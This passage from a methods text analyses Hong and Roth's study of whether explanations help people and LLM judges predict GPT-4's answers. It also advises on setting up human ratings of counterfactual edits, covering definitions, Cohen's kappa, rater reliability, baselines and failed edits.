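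| Type of new question | Flip rate | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Word substituted | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word changed | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| All types | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

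The explanations raised the overall accuracy of the volunteers' predictions by two percentage points. Even if each phase had 700 independent answers, the most the study's description allows, the standard error of that gain would be about 2.6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Meanwhile, the volunteers' average confidence that they understood GPT-4 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

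The second phase always followed the first, so practice or a second look at the question may have contributed to both increases. The volunteers' written reasons also show that explanations sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took the comparison as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer about police officers. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

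In this study, the flip rate is the share of altered questions that get a different answer from the original. It describes the test questions, so a high rate doesn't mean a better explanation, though it would for an editor. It mainly affects how hard the model's answers are to predict. A reader who always expects the model to repeat its first answer is right in 65 percent of cases when facts are added and 47 percent when an assumption is reversed (1 − flip rate). Across the seven types, the flip rate and the volunteers' accuracy without explanations correlate at −0.91. The comparison is rough because the flip rates don't come from the volunteers' 50 questions alone.

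If the classifier's prediction changes for only a few new inputs, readers can score well by assuming it never changes, and an explanation can't improve their accuracy much. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy of always guessing "no change", preferably with separate results for new inputs that changed the prediction and those that didn't.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers, and the models' gains look far larger than the volunteers'. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and by 15 to 16 for GPT-4.1. Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and each refusal counted as an error.

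Most of the gain came from fewer refusals. For example, when GPT-3.5-turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, it guessed on 91 percent of the GPT-4-written questions instead of 57 percent. Its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84 to 88 percent. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy on answered questions improved by two to three points for either judge, close to the volunteers' gain. This measure may understate the benefit, since the questions a judge answers only after seeing an explanation are probably harder.

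The judges were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. GPT-3.5-turbo made the same prediction as the volunteer about 60 percent of the time in both phases, and GPT-4.1, the stronger model, about 57 percent. If a volunteer and a judge each answered yes half the time, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance.

### Setting up a human check

Raters need a precise definition of each quality they score. Dobiczek and colleagues found that many studies check only whether a text reads like good English, while one that edited film reviews measured plausibility by whether the result was still a film review. Their own definition of fluency covers grammar, spelling, capitalization, the normal use of terms and whether the sentence is finished. They also described what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean.

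Their definition of plausibility is harder to use because it combines several requirements. The edit must resemble real texts from the field, express the target sentiment and use words that fit the domain. A score of 2 could mean a failure on any of these, so collecting a separate rating for each would be better. Fixing trivial formatting before the experts rate the edits also helps. All three editors returned one sentence without capital letters, and some of the experts' comments were about that.

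**Agreement between raters.** For labels or yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If raters agree 60 percent of the time and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, kappa is only 0.2. For ratings from 1 to 5, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Dobiczek and colleagues report no agreement figure, and their experts sometimes disagreed. One thought a PPLM edit sounded dovish, while another said it was no more dovish than the original.

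Averaging several ratings reduces this noise. If the scores of any two raters correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3 and five raters, the reliability is 0.68. Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation with an automatic score, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for this. The correction would change the correlation for perplexity from −0.06 to −0.07 and the one for edit distance from −0.21 to −0.25. This much disagreement among raters therefore couldn't explain why perplexity correlates so weakly with their ratings.

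**Baselines.** Fluency ratings need the unedited sentences as a baseline, mixed in with the edits so that raters can't tell which is which. A small edit keeps most of a human writer's words, so even an editor that changed nothing would score as well as the original author. In a prediction test, the baseline is a group that answers the same questions without the explanation. Using separate groups avoids the practice effect, but an evaluator needs about 1,500 independent answers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 65 percent at the usual significance level.

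**Failed edits.** Edits that reached the target label should be averaged separately from edits that didn't. About two thirds of Polyjuice's central-bank edits missed the target, so its human ratings are probably mostly for texts that couldn't explain the requested change. Dobiczek and colleagues recalculated the automatic scores for successful edits alone and found no major differences, but they don't break down the human ratings this way. In a prediction test, a failed edit can still be useful if readers see the label the classifier gave it. For instance, readers learn something about the classifier when they see that a review stays positive after "dull" becomes "boring", but they would be misled if the edit were presented as a successful flip.
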